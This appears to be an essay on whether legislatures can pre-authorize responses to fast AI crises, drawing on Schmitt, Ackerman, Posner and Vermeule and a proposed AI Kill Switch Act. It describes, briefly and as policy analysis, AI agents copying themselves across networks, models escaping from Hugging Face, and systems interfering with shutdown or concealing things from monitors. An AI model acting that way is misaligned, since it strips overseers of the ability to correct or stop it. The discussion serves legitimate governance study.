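# Machine-speed AI crises and emergency responses authorized in advance

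## What a machine-speed crisis is and what it means to authorize a response in advance

Suppose a group of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) starts copying itself from one company's network into others at two in the morning. The officials who could order a shutdown are asleep. By the time someone has woken them and explained the problem, the agents are running on machines in several countries.

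Machine-speed crises revive an old dispute over whether a legislature can decide on an emergency response beforehand or someone must hold unlimited power to decide at the time. The German jurist Carl Schmitt took the second view in 1922, arguing that no law can anticipate the worst emergencies. But stock exchanges, power grids and nuclear forces all have rules that settle in advance who or what acts when nobody has time to ask. It remains open whether AI emergencies resemble the cases those rules handle or the ones Schmitt had in mind.

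### Exception, decisionism and speed

Schmitt calls the worst kind of emergency the exception, meaning a situation of extreme peril that existing law did not foresee and cannot govern. A flood is not an exception in this sense if the country has a flood statute that works. Decisionism is the view that legal order ultimately rests on someone's decision, which no norm can fully determine. On this view, a constitution can name the person who decides, but it cannot specify what counts as an exception or how to respond to one.

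Schmitt (1888–1985) taught constitutional law in Bonn and Berlin during the Weimar Republic, the German democracy that ended in 1933, and made the argument in his short book *Political Theology*. He joined the Nazi party in May 1933. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*, he came to be seen as the regime's "Crown Jurist", defended Hitler's killing of political opponents without trial, and worked to purge German jurisprudence of Jewish influence. Academic rivals forced him from his position of power in 1936. After 1945 he never held another academic post, and he never repented. Scholars still disagree about whether his Weimar writings are separate from his Nazism or led directly to it. The argument about the exception needs an answer in either case, because lawyers who never served a dictatorship have taken it up.

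A machine-speed crisis is one in which serious harm can occur before the responsible people can detect it, deliberate and act. Even a fairly slow event can qualify if the institutions responsible are slower. The campaign group ControlAI says in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that a developer who notices a serious problem in another company's AI system could need hours, days or longer to reach the right people and persuade them to shut it down. Even several days are enough time to intervene only if somebody knows there is a reason to. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models that had broken into Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models, moved around the internet unchecked for four days, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office in *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026).

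Loss of control is defined by severity rather than speed, so only some cases are machine-speed crises. It means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control, and that people can regain control only at very great cost or not at all. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) takes this definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report and applies it to events of very different speeds. The fastest is a "cascade event", in which a feedback loop among many AI systems outpaces human oversight without any system intending it, much like a flash crash in a financial market. The slowest is "slow capture", in which people come to depend on AI over years and gradually lose the skill to manage without it.

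A crisis can be fast without being unforeseeable. Stock exchanges have rules written in advance for prices that collapse within minutes, while a constitutional breakdown can take months and still fall outside every existing law. So speed alone does not establish Schmitt's conclusion. It supports his argument by leaving a parliament or court no time to fill a gap in the law, but he still has to show that the gap exists. Speed is also a problem for his own remedy, because even a person with unlimited power may not be able to respond in time.

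### The parts of an emergency arrangement

An emergency arrangement has several parts, and its drafters can be strict about one and careless about another. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a useful example. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would apply to companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from a covered AI system, meaning one that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop.

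| Part | What it settles | In the AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The condition, in words or numbers, on which the power or response depends | The Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. The AI system has interfered with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealed something from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct, or entered a "loss-of-control scenario" |
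| Actor | Who, or what, may respond | The Secretary, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Permitted acts | What the actor may do | Order the company to take proportionate action, up to shutting the system down |
| Duration | How long the response may last | No stated end date |
| Review | Who examines the decision, and when | A report to Congress; a petition to the Secretary within 48 hours; a petition to a federal appeals court within 60 days |
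| Override | The ability to stop, reverse or replace a response already under way | The Secretary on reconsideration, or the court. A petition to the Secretary does not suspend the order |

The Secretary may give an emergency order only once an incident "has occurred", so evidence that one is about to occur would not be enough. The bill does ask the Secretary to consider requiring companies to be able to take milder steps, such as throttling a system, when there is a credible risk. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, so the Secretary could order a shutdown quickly but might not learn of the incident until two weeks after the company does. If the Secretary doesn't answer a company's petition within five days, the petition is considered refused. Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass the bill between the November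 elections and the new year, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Lieu's bill defines the emergency at length but sets no time limit. The Roman Republic had nearly the opposite arrangement, which *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) describes. The Romans did not define what counted as a crisis, but when the Senate saw one, it could propose that the two consuls, the ordinary heads of government, appoint a dictator. A consul could not appoint himself, and the dictator served for six months at most, with no renewal. The dictator had the power of life and death but depended on the Senate for money and could not launch an offensive war. Some ninety men held the office over three hundred years, and by Ackerman's account none of them broke the six-month rule.

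### Three forms of authorization in advance

Pre-authorization means deciding before a crisis who may take what actions, under what conditions, for how long, and subject to what review. Its three forms differ in how much they leave to judgment during the crisis.

A standing power is one that an official may use on judging that a stated condition is met. For example, a head teacher may be allowed to close the school if she judges the roads too icy. She still has to decide how icy is too icy and whether to close for the morning or the whole day. Lieu's bill would create a standing power over AI, and American officials have already found one in older law. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export control law to order Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal,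 2026) recounts that the order led to a worldwide shutdown because Anthropic cannot check its users' nationality at scale. The article also summarizes the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's objection that the United States has no coherent legal framework for when, or by what standard, to use so large a power. The episode shows that a law with a different main purpose can reach frontier AI, so new dangers do not always fall outside existing law. But if Rozenshtein is right, the official who used that law had very little standard to apply.

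Predelegation is permission given in advance for a subordinate to act when the superior cannot be reached or time is too short. For example, parents may sign a form that lets a summer camp leader consent to urgent surgery for their child if nobody can reach them. The leader must judge whether the case is urgent and whether the parents are out of reach, but the parents have already chosen which decision to delegate. Gruetzemacher suggests that similar protocols may be needed for shutting down critical infrastructure without further orders if nobody can reach the people in charge of it during an extreme loss of control.

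An automatic response starts when a measured condition is met, without a human deciding at the time. A fire sprinkler, for example, opens at a set temperature whether or not anyone is in the building. A circuit breaker, one common kind of automatic response, halts an activity for a fixed time when a measured quantity crosses a set level. American stock exchanges use them to stop trading when prices fall steeply. Gruetzemacher compares such halts with the emergency shutdown of nuclear reactors and the automatic disconnection of power grids, and argues that engineers could build equivalents for AI now with fairly little political difficulty.

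The phrase "kill switch" covers more than one of these forms. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account. The halt may be instant, but a person has to trigger it. The same article describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that would run only with valid authorization. If the authorization lapsed, the chips would stop without anyone having to notice a problem.

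The head teacher's case leaves the most to judge on the day, the camp leader's leaves less, and the sprinkler's leaves the least. This order holds only in typical cases, since a vaguely worded predelegation can give a subordinate more freedom than a tightly worded standing power gives a minister. Less judgment is not always better. Gruetzemacher favors circuit breakers for accidental failures, which tend to stop once the interacting systems are separated, but prefers deliberate, authorized escalation against an AI system that works to evade its controllers. Gruetzemacher thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for the most drastic step, shutting down power and other critical infrastructure, because a false alarm could itself be a catastrophe.

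### Four positions, and where they part

Schmitt's decisionism holds that law can at most name who decides on the exception and can never guide the decision. Posner and Vermeule (2011) take a neo-Schmittian view of executive power in *The Executive Unbound*, arguing that modern crises concentrate power in the executive whatever the constitution provides, and that politics and public opinion restrain it better than law does. Ackerman's emergency constitution would let the executive act alone for one week, or two if the legislature is not in session. Continuing would then require a majority vote, and after that a "supermajoritarian escalator" would require a larger legislative majority for each renewal (60 percent, then 70, then 80). Supporters of pre-authorization want the response itself ready before the crisis begins; Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in the RAND study *Strengthening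 Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, call for well-defined escalation protocols and regular exercises to test them.

The last two complement each other, since Ackerman's scheme mostly governs how long a power lasts and pre-authorization mostly governs how a response starts. But Ackerman wrote about terrorist attacks, after which a government has days to prevent a second strike, and the officials asleep at two in the morning do not have that long.

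How much this matters depends on how fast AI crises unfold. Officials can decide in more or less the usual way if a crisis takes days, and Ackerman's timetable still works. If it takes minutes, neither a parliament nor Schmitt's sovereign will act in time, which leaves predelegation and automatic responses.

People also disagree about whether written powers restrain anyone, and they could still disagree about this if they agreed about speed. In *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, Posner and Vermeule compare the aftermath of the September 11 attacks with the 2008 financial crisis. They argue that in both cases Congress delegated large new powers to the executive, and that political processes shaped the outcome more than legal constraints did. If they are right, even a statute with all six parts may fail to restrain the executive in the next crisis. The arguments of Ackerman and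 the supporters of pre-authorization depend on legal limits holding at least some of the time.

It can also be unclear whether an event meets the trigger for an emergency response. General terms have what legal philosophers call open texture, meaning that unforeseen cases can leave it unsettled whether the term applies. Lieu's bill uses the phrase "interference with" an instruction to shut down, and it is not obvious whether an AI agent interferes if it first finishes saving its files. A clearer definition would still leave the application problem, which is that no rule settles by itself whether a particular case falls under it. The figure of $100 million is precise, but somebody has to estimate the damage while it is still going on. As of 2025, Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Klaassen and Frazier (2026),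 in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, still found it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. A decisionist would say that only a decision not bound by rules can close this gap, while a more ordinary lawyer would see it as the kind of uncertainty that courts regularly deal with, though they usually have more than a night to do so.

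Automatic responses could avoid some of these problems because a sensor measures a number and does not have to interpret a phrase. But a breaker can trip when nothing is wrong, or fail to trip because it measures the wrong quantity. Even with a reliable breaker, it is unclear who decided that the machine should act. If an automatic halt cuts the power to a data center while everyone responsible is asleep, supporters of pre-authorization need to be able to say that the legislature made that decision when it passed the rule. If the engineers who picked the threshold really made it, then pre-authorization has not eliminated Schmitt's unbound decider, because the engineers filled that role before the crisis.

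## Schmitt's claim and the case that speed strengthens it

Schmitt (1922) opens *Political Theology* with the sentence "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception" and spends the rest of the first chapter, about ten pages, defending this unbound decider. Schmitt gives the same person two decisions: whether an exception exists and what to do about it. Tracy Strong notes in the foreword to the English edition that "decides on" covers both.

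### From unforeseen emergencies to unlimited power

Schmitt doesn't number his premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Legislators write general rules, and a general rule covers the kinds of situation its authors had in mind.
2. An extreme emergency may be of a kind that nobody had in mind, so legislators cannot fully define in advance when one exists.
3. For the same reason, they cannot list in advance what officials will have to do about it.
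4. Somebody has to settle both questions when the emergency comes, or the state may not survive.
5. The most that the authors of a constitution can do is name that person.
6. That person's authority is therefore unlimited, both over when to use it and over what to do with it.

The claims about when an emergency exists, what to do about it and who should act are independent. Regulators might agree that an AI system copying itself onto other companies' computers is an emergency and still not know whether to cut the network connections or the power. Or they might have an excellent shutdown procedure but no good definition of when to use it. Legislators who can supply neither a definition nor a procedure may still be able to name an official and set a date on which the official's powers end.

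Schmitt's further reason for doubting that legislators can define an emergency is that rules work only under roughly normal conditions, and no rule applies to chaos. A law about stopping at red lights is no use after an earthquake has knocked out the lights. So somebody has to judge whether conditions are normal enough for the rules to apply. This is a good point, but it shows only that someone must use judgment, not that one person must do so alone or that nobody may check the result.

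Schmitt writes that nobody can anticipate the details of an extreme emergency or spell out how to end it, and in the next sentence he concludes that the authority to deal with it "must necessarily be unlimited". "Unlimited" could mean that nobody has listed everything the official may do, or that nobody may stop the official. His premises support only the first reading. Parents who leave a child with a babysitter can't list everything that might go wrong, so they tell her to use her judgment. They can still tell her that they will be back at eleven and that she mustn't drive the child anywhere, and ask her afterwards what she did.

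Jean Bodin, a sixteenth-century French jurist whom Schmitt admired for tying sovereignty to emergencies, offers the closest thing to a supporting argument. Bodin asked whether a prince's promises to the people still bind him when he urgently needs to break them. He argued that if the prince had to consult a senate before setting a law aside, the people would rule at some times and the prince at others, which he thought absurd. This argument supports letting an official act without prior permission, but it does not justify stopping a court from examining the act two days later. The Roman Republic also did roughly what Bodin thought absurd, since its dictators could not take office until the Senate and a consul had acted.

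Schmitt wrote that limits such as mutual control, a fixed duration or a list of powers would make the question of sovereignty less important but would not eliminate it. He also accepted that many emergency decrees have nothing to do with the exception, because what characterizes an exception is unlimited authority. But a few pages earlier he had described the exception as a case of extreme peril, such as a danger to the existence of the state. Under that description, it is an open question whether unlimited authority is the best way to deal with an exception. If unlimited authority is instead part of the definition, Schmitt's conclusion is trivially true, and it remains open whether any AI crisis would be an exception. His conclusion gives legislators a reason to change how they prepare for AI only if "exception" means a case of extreme peril.

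### The dictator with a commission

A year before *Political Theology*, Schmitt described a much more limited kind of emergency power in *Dictatorship* (1921), which distinguishes commissarial from sovereign dictators. A commissarial dictator holds a commission from an existing state to deal with a crisis and restore the previous order. He has a specified task and a fixed term, and he may suspend the constitution but not abolish it. A sovereign dictator sets out to create a new order, usually after the old one has collapsed. Schmitt gave Abraham Lincoln in the American Civil War as an example of the commissarial kind. Strong suggests Charles de Gaulle in 1958, when France replaced its constitution, as a partial example of the sovereign kind.

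Scholars disagree about what became of this distinction. McCormick (1997), in *Emergency Powers*, sees a sharp change between the two books. He argues that in 1921 Schmitt still thought the ordinary, rule-bound state was worth restoring, but that by 1922 Schmitt wanted a potentially all-powerful sovereign who would also free the state from its own procedures. LSE's *Book Review* of *Dictatorship* describes the two figures as merging into the concept of sovereignty. Strong resists McCormick's conclusion and thinks *Political Theology* is about what makes both kinds of dictatorship possible. Whoever is right, the 1921 book describes an official with great freedom over means but firm limits on time and purpose, and the 1922 argument leaves no room for such an official.

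Pre-authorization resembles commissarial dictatorship in that someone other than the holder grants the power, for a particular purpose, and expects normal government to resume afterwards. The main difference is that the commissarial dictator chose his own methods, while supporters of pre-authorization want to choose at least some methods beforehand. An automatic response departs further from the older model because nobody receives a commission. Proposals can also be looser than it was. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, for example, sets no end date.

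The resemblance does not hold if there is no previous order left to restore. A permanent loss of control over powerful AI systems might leave a country's institutions unable to govern it, and a plan for returning to normal would then be useless. Schmitt's sovereign would at least have permission to build a new order, but a sovereign who had lost control of the AI systems would have no obvious advantage over anyone else in building it.

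Some emergency powers fit neither description well. *Schmitt, Locke, and the Limits of Liberalism* criticizes debates about emergencies for relying on rigid oppositions, including the one between commissarial and sovereign dictatorship. The English philosopher John Locke allowed rulers "prerogative", a discretion to act for the public good without the authority of a law, although Schmitt believed that Locke had no place for the exception. A person can therefore accept that officials will sometimes need to go beyond what statutes authorize without accepting Schmitt's idea of sovereignty.

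### How speed could help Schmitt

Schmitt's 1922 argument does not involve speed. One of the gaps in the law he discusses arises when a parliament has passed no budget, and such a crisis can last for months.

Schmitt turned to the problem of time in 1935, when he was defending the Nazi regime. As the political theorist William Scheuerman recounts in *The Economic State of Emergency* (2000), Schmitt argued that liberal states separate making law from applying it. In his view, a statute reflects what legislators knew when they passed it, so judges and officials who apply it to a changing economy always act too late. Schmitt thought that the U.S. Supreme Court was right to find Roosevelt's economic emergency powers incompatible with liberal principles, and that Roosevelt was right to want them anyway. Schmitt's solution was to abolish the separation between making and applying law. In Nazi Germany,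 he wrote, law was the immediate will and plan of the Führer, so the delay disappeared. Scheuerman points out that Schmitt assumed, without offering evidence, that Hitler had the enormous wisdom this would require.

By the last years of the war, Schmitt was describing the same acceleration with dismay in a lecture he published as an essay in 1950. *Carl Schmitt's European Jurisprudence* (von Bogdandy, Mehring and Hussain, 2022) includes the essay in English. In it, Schmitt recounts how European governments after 1914 increasingly replaced statutes with decrees, which people called "motorised law", and then added directives, or "motorised decrees". An agency could issue a directive without announcing it publicly and change it overnight. Schmitt advised legal scholars to protect the unity and consistency of the law rather than join in the acceleration.

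In one of Schmitt's examples, the German president imposed an emergency tax decree on December 7, 1923, under Article 48, the Weimar constitution's emergency clause, because parliament had not passed an enabling act fast enough. The enabling act is dated December 8. A one-day delay hardly threatens the state's existence, so the example is better evidence that governments are impatient than that they face exceptions.

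Scheuerman thinks Schmitt noticed something real but explained it badly. Schmitt blamed legal positivism, the doctrine that law is whatever the state has validly enacted. Scheuerman puts more of the blame on capitalism, in which firms profit by producing and trading faster than their rivals, so governments have to intervene faster too. Legislatures have responded by giving executives broad emergency powers, and have often left those powers in place. A 1974 U.S. Senate report found at least 470 significant emergency statutes with no time limit.

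Rapid change also makes it harder to write laws that last. Scheuerman argues in *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* that even skilled drafters foresee less when technology and working life change within a few years. Broad wording helps only up to a point, because judges who keep reinterpreting a phrase such as "cruel and unusual punishment" are eventually writing new law. AI legislation could have a similar problem. Lieu's bill covers only systems that were expensive to develop, so it could miss an equally dangerous system trained by a cheaper method.

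Fast events favor whoever can act without consulting others. Scheuerman, in *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time*, explains that liberal constitutions rely on an executive that reacts quickly and on legislatures and courts that deliberate, so acceleration unbalances them. Scheuerman (2024), in *Time and the Separation of Powers*, also finds that acceleration disrupts the timing on which the separation of powers depends. This explains why executives gain power but does not show that they use it well, and Scheuerman would rather find legal forms that can cope with speed while keeping the protections of liberal law.

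Together these observations support Schmitt's claim better than his own argument did. Because AI changes quickly, some AI emergency will probably differ from anything legislators planned for. It may also unfold too quickly for them to pass a new law. An official with a fixed list of powers may then lack the one that is needed. If the harm is permanent, as it could be after a loss of control, correcting the list afterward would be too late. It might therefore be safer to give one person whatever power the situation demands and accept the risk of abuse.

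### What legislators can do without foresight

The argument is probably right that some AI emergency will surprise everyone, but it doesn't follow that most will. Lieu's bill already describes AI systems that interfere with a shutdown or conceal things from a monitor. Officials can rehearse for those cases, and the practice may help in stranger ones. Schmitt could accept all this, since he never claimed that every emergency was an exception. He even said that whether the exception can ever disappear is not a question for lawyers. So each emergency plan that works leaves fewer cases for his sovereign to decide without refuting his claim.

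Legislators can set other limits without predicting what an AI system will do. They can make an official's powers lapse after a week, forbid the official to postpone an election, or require a written record for a court to read later. A fast crisis is a reason for shorter time limits. The first response may have to come within minutes, but the cleanup may last for months, and a legislature has time to meet during it.

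The argument for a sovereign also assumes that abuse of power is the smaller risk. It rests mainly on the claim that harm from AI could be permanent, but an official who uses an emergency to abolish elections may do permanent harm too. *Order, Crisis, and Redemption* (2023) argues that Schmitt's willingness to use exceptional measures risked destroying the order he wanted to preserve, much as an autoimmune disease attacks the body. The book links his ideas to the Nazi takeover that ended the Weimar Republic. Schmitt observed that public order means different things to a militaristic bureaucracy, a self-governing body with a commercial spirit and a radical party. If one person decides what counts as an AI emergency, much depends on which of these that person resembles.

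### When nobody can decide in time

Schmitt's remedy also involves a delay, because someone has to notice the problem and explain it to the sovereign, who then has to think. If a parliament needs two weeks to act, one person with full power has an advantage in a crisis that takes three days, but both are too late in one that takes ten seconds. The speed argument for a sovereign therefore works only when there is too little time for a vote but enough for a briefing. Even then, the sovereign needs information as well as power. An official with unlimited authority could have done nothing about the models that broke into Hugging Face without knowing that they were loose.

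A sovereign who wants to influence a crisis that lasts seconds has to give instructions beforehand, either to a subordinate or to a machine. But an instruction such as "cut the connection if outgoing traffic passes this level" is a general rule, and whoever writes it has to guess what the crisis will be like. Schmitt argued that such rules cannot cover the exception. At machine speed, then, a decisionist also has to authorize responses in advance, and so loses the main reason for preferring a sovereign to a legislature as the author of the rules.

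A decisionist can answer that the sovereign never needed to respond first, because Schmitt defined sovereignty as a monopoly over the last decision, including the decision whether conditions are normal. Suppose a circuit breaker disconnects a data center at two in the morning. Somebody still has to decide whether to reconnect it at six. Somebody could also have switched off the breaker the day before, or could decide after it trips that the event is so unlike what the planners imagined that officials should ignore the rest of the plan. On this view, a prepared plan works only as long as whoever makes the last decision allows it to.

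This reply is partly right. No plan can determine by itself whether it fits the case, and a breaker that a president can switch off at will offers little protection against that president. But on this view a rule can still govern the first response to an extreme emergency, and in a crisis that lasts seconds, the first response may be the only one that matters. If the harm is permanent, someone who overrides the plan four hours later can decide only how to deal with the consequences. The decisionist might say that the sovereign had already decided by leaving the plan in force. But that decision was made on an ordinary day with plenty of time for debate, unless the engineers who set the threshold were really the ones who made it.

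The power to make the final decision doesn't have to be unlimited either. Legislators can specify who may override a halt, require a second official to agree, and let a court review the decision. A decisionist can still object that a sufficiently powerful leader would ignore these rules. That may be so, but such a leader could ignore them just as easily in a six-month budget dispute, so the objection applies to legal limits in any crisis, regardless of its speed.

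## The claim that legislatures cannot bind executives in fast crises

Legislators could write sensible limits on emergency power that turn out to make no difference. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, law professors at Chicago and Harvard, have argued along these lines since *Terror in the Balance* (2007), which defended judicial deference to the executive on how to balance liberty against security. *The Executive Unbound* goes further, arguing that law restrains American presidents only weakly even when there is no crisis.

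Posner and Vermeule's argument borrows from Schmitt but does not depend on his being right about foresight. They point out that even if rules could anticipate every future event perfectly, legislatures would often have no incentive to adopt them. Supporters of an AI shutdown law therefore need to show that Congress would pass it and later enforce it, as well as that a good law could be drafted.

### Why Congress and the courts come too late

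Before a crisis, few legislators know who would gain or lose from an emergency statute. This makes them fairly impartial, but it also gives nobody a strong motive to put the statute ahead of other business. Experts knew for years that al-Qaeda might carry out a devastating attack and that trouble in the mortgage market might spread, yet nobody could persuade elected officials to spend much on either danger.

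In a crisis, the executive has secret information and can act the same day, while Congress has to work through hundreds of members, two chambers and a committee system. Officials can't wait for a new statute, so they use an old one, as Franklin Roosevelt did in 1933 when he closed the banks under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. The executive then asks Congress for new powers. Congress can usually protect itself by doing nothing, but a frightened public won't accept that. The executive's proposal is the obvious one to vote on, and congressional leaders fear being blamed for blocking it.

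Posner and Vermeule describe the executive as asking to take three steps forward in a crisis and Congress as letting it take two. Congress may win real concessions, but the executive still ends up with far more power than it had the day before the crisis.

Courts act even later, because someone has to sue first. By the time judges rule, the emergency measure has usually worked or failed. Judges also know less than the officials they review and don't want to be blamed for the next attack. Posner and Vermeule cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who found in 2005 that every serious challenge to presidential power since September 11 had failed in the D.C. Circuit, an influential federal appeals court.

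### Black holes and grey holes

A legal black hole is an area where a statute or legal rule exempts the executive from legal limits or stops courts from reviewing its actions. In a grey hole, legal limits exist but are so weak that the government can do more or less as it pleases. For example, a school has a black hole if teachers may give detentions without a reason, and a grey hole if they must give a reason but the head accepts any they offer.

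In *Our Schmittian Administrative Law*, Vermeule (2009) argues that American administrative law contains both legal black holes and grey holes, and that hoping to eliminate them is utopian. His main example is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how federal agencies make rules and how courts review them. As *Mending Holes in the Rule of (Administrative) Law* summarizes his argument, the act's exceptions create black holes, and judges create grey holes by relaxing flexible standards such as "reasonableness" and "good cause" during a crisis. An agency with good cause can skip the public consultation that normally comes before a new rule.

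The 2008 bank bailout shows the difference between a black hole and a grey hole. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson's draft bill would have created a black hole by barring courts from reviewing his decisions at all. The final act let courts ask whether a decision was arbitrary but ruled out injunctions against some of the main programs. Posner and Vermeule predicted that this would be a grey hole, since a judge could hardly say what Paulson should have paid for a security whose market had collapsed. A judge reviewing an emergency shutdown of an AI system might have similar trouble, because the evidence would be technical and the developer and the government would hold most of it.

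There is less evidence on how often judges and agencies relax the rules in a crisis. An article in the online magazine Law & Liberty looked briefly at how agencies use the good-cause exception. It suggested a pattern at odds with Vermeule's account, though the writer would not call it research.

Vermeule shares this vocabulary with the legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus, who draws the opposite conclusion from it. In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), Dyzenhaus argues that law is a moral resource for a country under great stress, and that legislatures and executives must join judges in upholding it. He thinks grey holes can be worse than black ones because they make unchecked power look lawful. Posner and Vermeule reply that ranking them is pointless because any statute delegating emergency power will contain both. That may be true, but legislators can still choose how many to leave. Congress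 removed the ban on judicial review from Paulson's draft. If the replacement was weak, that was partly because Congress itself ruled out injunctions.

### The crises of 2001 and 2008

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration shut down air travel at once and asked Congress for a general power to "deter and pre-empt" terrorism. Congress refused, and the authorization it enacted on September 18 covered force only against those connected with the attacks. The Patriot Act, enacted on October 26, gave law enforcement new search and surveillance powers. Republicans worried about civil liberties secured end dates for some of these powers, but when the dates arrived, Congress extended the provisions twice for short periods and then made 14 of the 16 permanent.

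The administration also defied existing statutes on surveillance and torture. The Supreme Court did not rule on the merits of a case about the president's counterterrorism powers until 2004, when it mostly sided with the government on detention. It ruled against the government in 2006 and 2008, but did not order anyone's release in either case.

The government's response to the financial crisis also began with an old statute. In September 2008, the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG with an $85 billion loan under a Depression-era law. That law allowed only loans, but the government also received 79.9 percent of AIG's shares, so the deal looked much like a purchase. On September 19, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked Congress for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets. The House rejected an expanded version of his bill on September 29 by 228 votes to 205, and the Dow Jones index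 fell 778 points that day. The Senate passed a revised bill on October 1, and on October 3 the House approved it and President Bush signed it.

The act let Paulson buy almost any security, which was more power than he had requested. Within weeks he dropped the plan to buy mortgage assets and put the money into bank shares. In December, after failing to get a separate bill to rescue the carmakers, the administration used money from the same act instead. Congress had kept the right to block the second $350 billion, but in January 2009 the Senate voted 52 to 42 against doing so.

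The House vote is good evidence against the thesis, but the House's reversal over the next four days is good evidence for it. Posner and Vermeule explain the reversal as a self-fulfilling crisis of authority. Investors had expected the bill to pass, so its defeat suggested that the government could not agree on any policy. Rejecting the executive's plan then became dangerous even for legislators who thought it was bad. The same could happen in an AI crisis if a public quarrel over a shutdown made companies doubt that any order would hold.

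One of Posner and Vermeule's footnotes contains a partial exception. In July 2008, before the worst of the crisis, Congress gave the Treasury a temporary power to buy the obligations of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and the Treasury used it in September. Congress can act ahead of an emergency when it sees one coming. But this statute gave the executive a power, and Posner and Vermeule are more doubtful that Congress will impose limits on the executive.

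Law & Liberty's *The Adhoc-racy and the Rule of Law in the 2008 Financial Crisis* accepts that officials had to improvise when the bank Bear Stearns was collapsing in March 2008, but criticizes them for persistently failing to define clear principles afterward. On this view, some of the improvisation that Posner and Vermeule treat as inevitable was a choice, because officials had six months between Bear Stearns and AIG to prepare something better.

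### Public opinion in place of law

Posner and Vermeule think that politics and reputation still constrain presidents. Presidents want to win reelection, and in their second term they still care about their place in history. They also need the public to trust them with decisions it can't easily judge. So a president with good motives has reason to do things that one with bad motives would lose too much by doing, such as appointing political opponents or releasing damaging information.

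They use this theory to explain why the Bush administration behaved differently in the two crises. After September 11, Bush's approval rating rose above 80 percent, and his lawyers claimed that the Constitution let him override statutes. Just before the financial crisis, his approval rating was in the 30s. During that crisis, the administration made no constitutional claims and worked harder to win over Congress. Posner and Vermeule find that differences in law, the size of the threat, and public fear are weaker explanations for the contrast.

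However, credibility restrains a president slowly, because voters need to learn what the president did, and in a crisis that lasts minutes they will learn it afterward. A president may hold back for fear of later blame, but if the crisis began while everyone was asleep, failing to act may look worse than acting too harshly. Much of the evidence could also be secret, so voters might never find out whether an AI shutdown was necessary.

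### What *Chadha* removed

In the 1970s, Congress was angry about Vietnam and Watergate and tried to bind presidents in advance. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. The president must withdraw them after 60 days, or 90 if a safe withdrawal takes longer, unless Congress has approved the operation. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 dealt with the open-ended emergency powers that the Senate had found in hundreds of statutes. A declared emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress is supposed to consider every six months whether to end it.

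Both laws also let Congress stop the president by a concurrent resolution, which requires a majority in each house but not the president's signature. The Supreme Court made such resolutions unusable for this purpose in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). In that case, the House of Representatives, acting alone under a provision of immigration law, had overruled an immigration judge's decision to let Jagdish Chadha stay in the United States. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. A concurrent resolution fails this test because it is not presented to the president.

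Congress amended the National Emergencies Act in 1985 to require a joint resolution for ending an emergency, and the president can veto a joint resolution. Ending an emergency that the president wants to keep therefore takes two-thirds of both houses instead of a simple majority. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to build a border wall. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override the veto.

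The 60-day limit in the War Powers Resolution applies without a vote in Congress, so *Chadha* left it in place. But someone still has to decide when hostilities are under way. In 2011 the Obama administration continued its air campaign in Libya past the limit, arguing that the operation did not amount to "hostilities", and Congress did not stop it. This fits Posner and Vermeule's argument that the coalition behind such a law breaks up as new issues arise, and that later members of Congress lack the will to enforce it.

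*Chadha* is also a problem for Posner and Vermeule's argument. If one court decision made it much harder for Congress to end an emergency, then part of Congress's weakness comes from a legal rule rather than the nature of crises. South Korea's constitution, by contrast, lets a parliamentary majority demand an end to martial law, and in December 2024 the National Assembly did so within hours. Posner and Vermeule say only that their analysis partly generalizes to other countries, depending on how closely those countries' institutions resemble American ones.

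### Why Paulson knelt

On September 25, 2008, after a White House meeting on the bailout collapsed, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson knelt before House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and pleaded for legislation. Huq (2012), in *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, asks why he would have done this if Congress hardly mattered. The subject was highly technical and the danger immediate, so the executive should have been at its most dominant. Yet officials had just told congressional leaders that the Federal Reserve had reached the limits of its legal authority.

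Huq also gives slower examples. Congress stopped President Obama from emptying the prison at Guantánamo Bay by forbidding the Pentagon to spend money on transferring detainees. In 2011 Obama declined to raise the federal debt ceiling on his own, although Posner and Vermeule had urged him in the *New York Times* to do so. Unlike Posner and Vermeule, who treat politics as a substitute for law, Huq concludes that the two work together. A spending ban, for instance, gives a president's opponents something specific to defend.

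Posner and Vermeule can reply that Paulson got his money eight days after he knelt, along with powers he had not requested. They can add that the Guantánamo dispute lasted for years, giving Congress plenty of time to organize. This is a fair answer about Guantánamo but a weaker one about the debt ceiling, where there was a deadline and the president could point to a crisis. However, Huq reports that judicial orders account for less than 4 percent of releases from Guantánamo, which supports their view of the courts.

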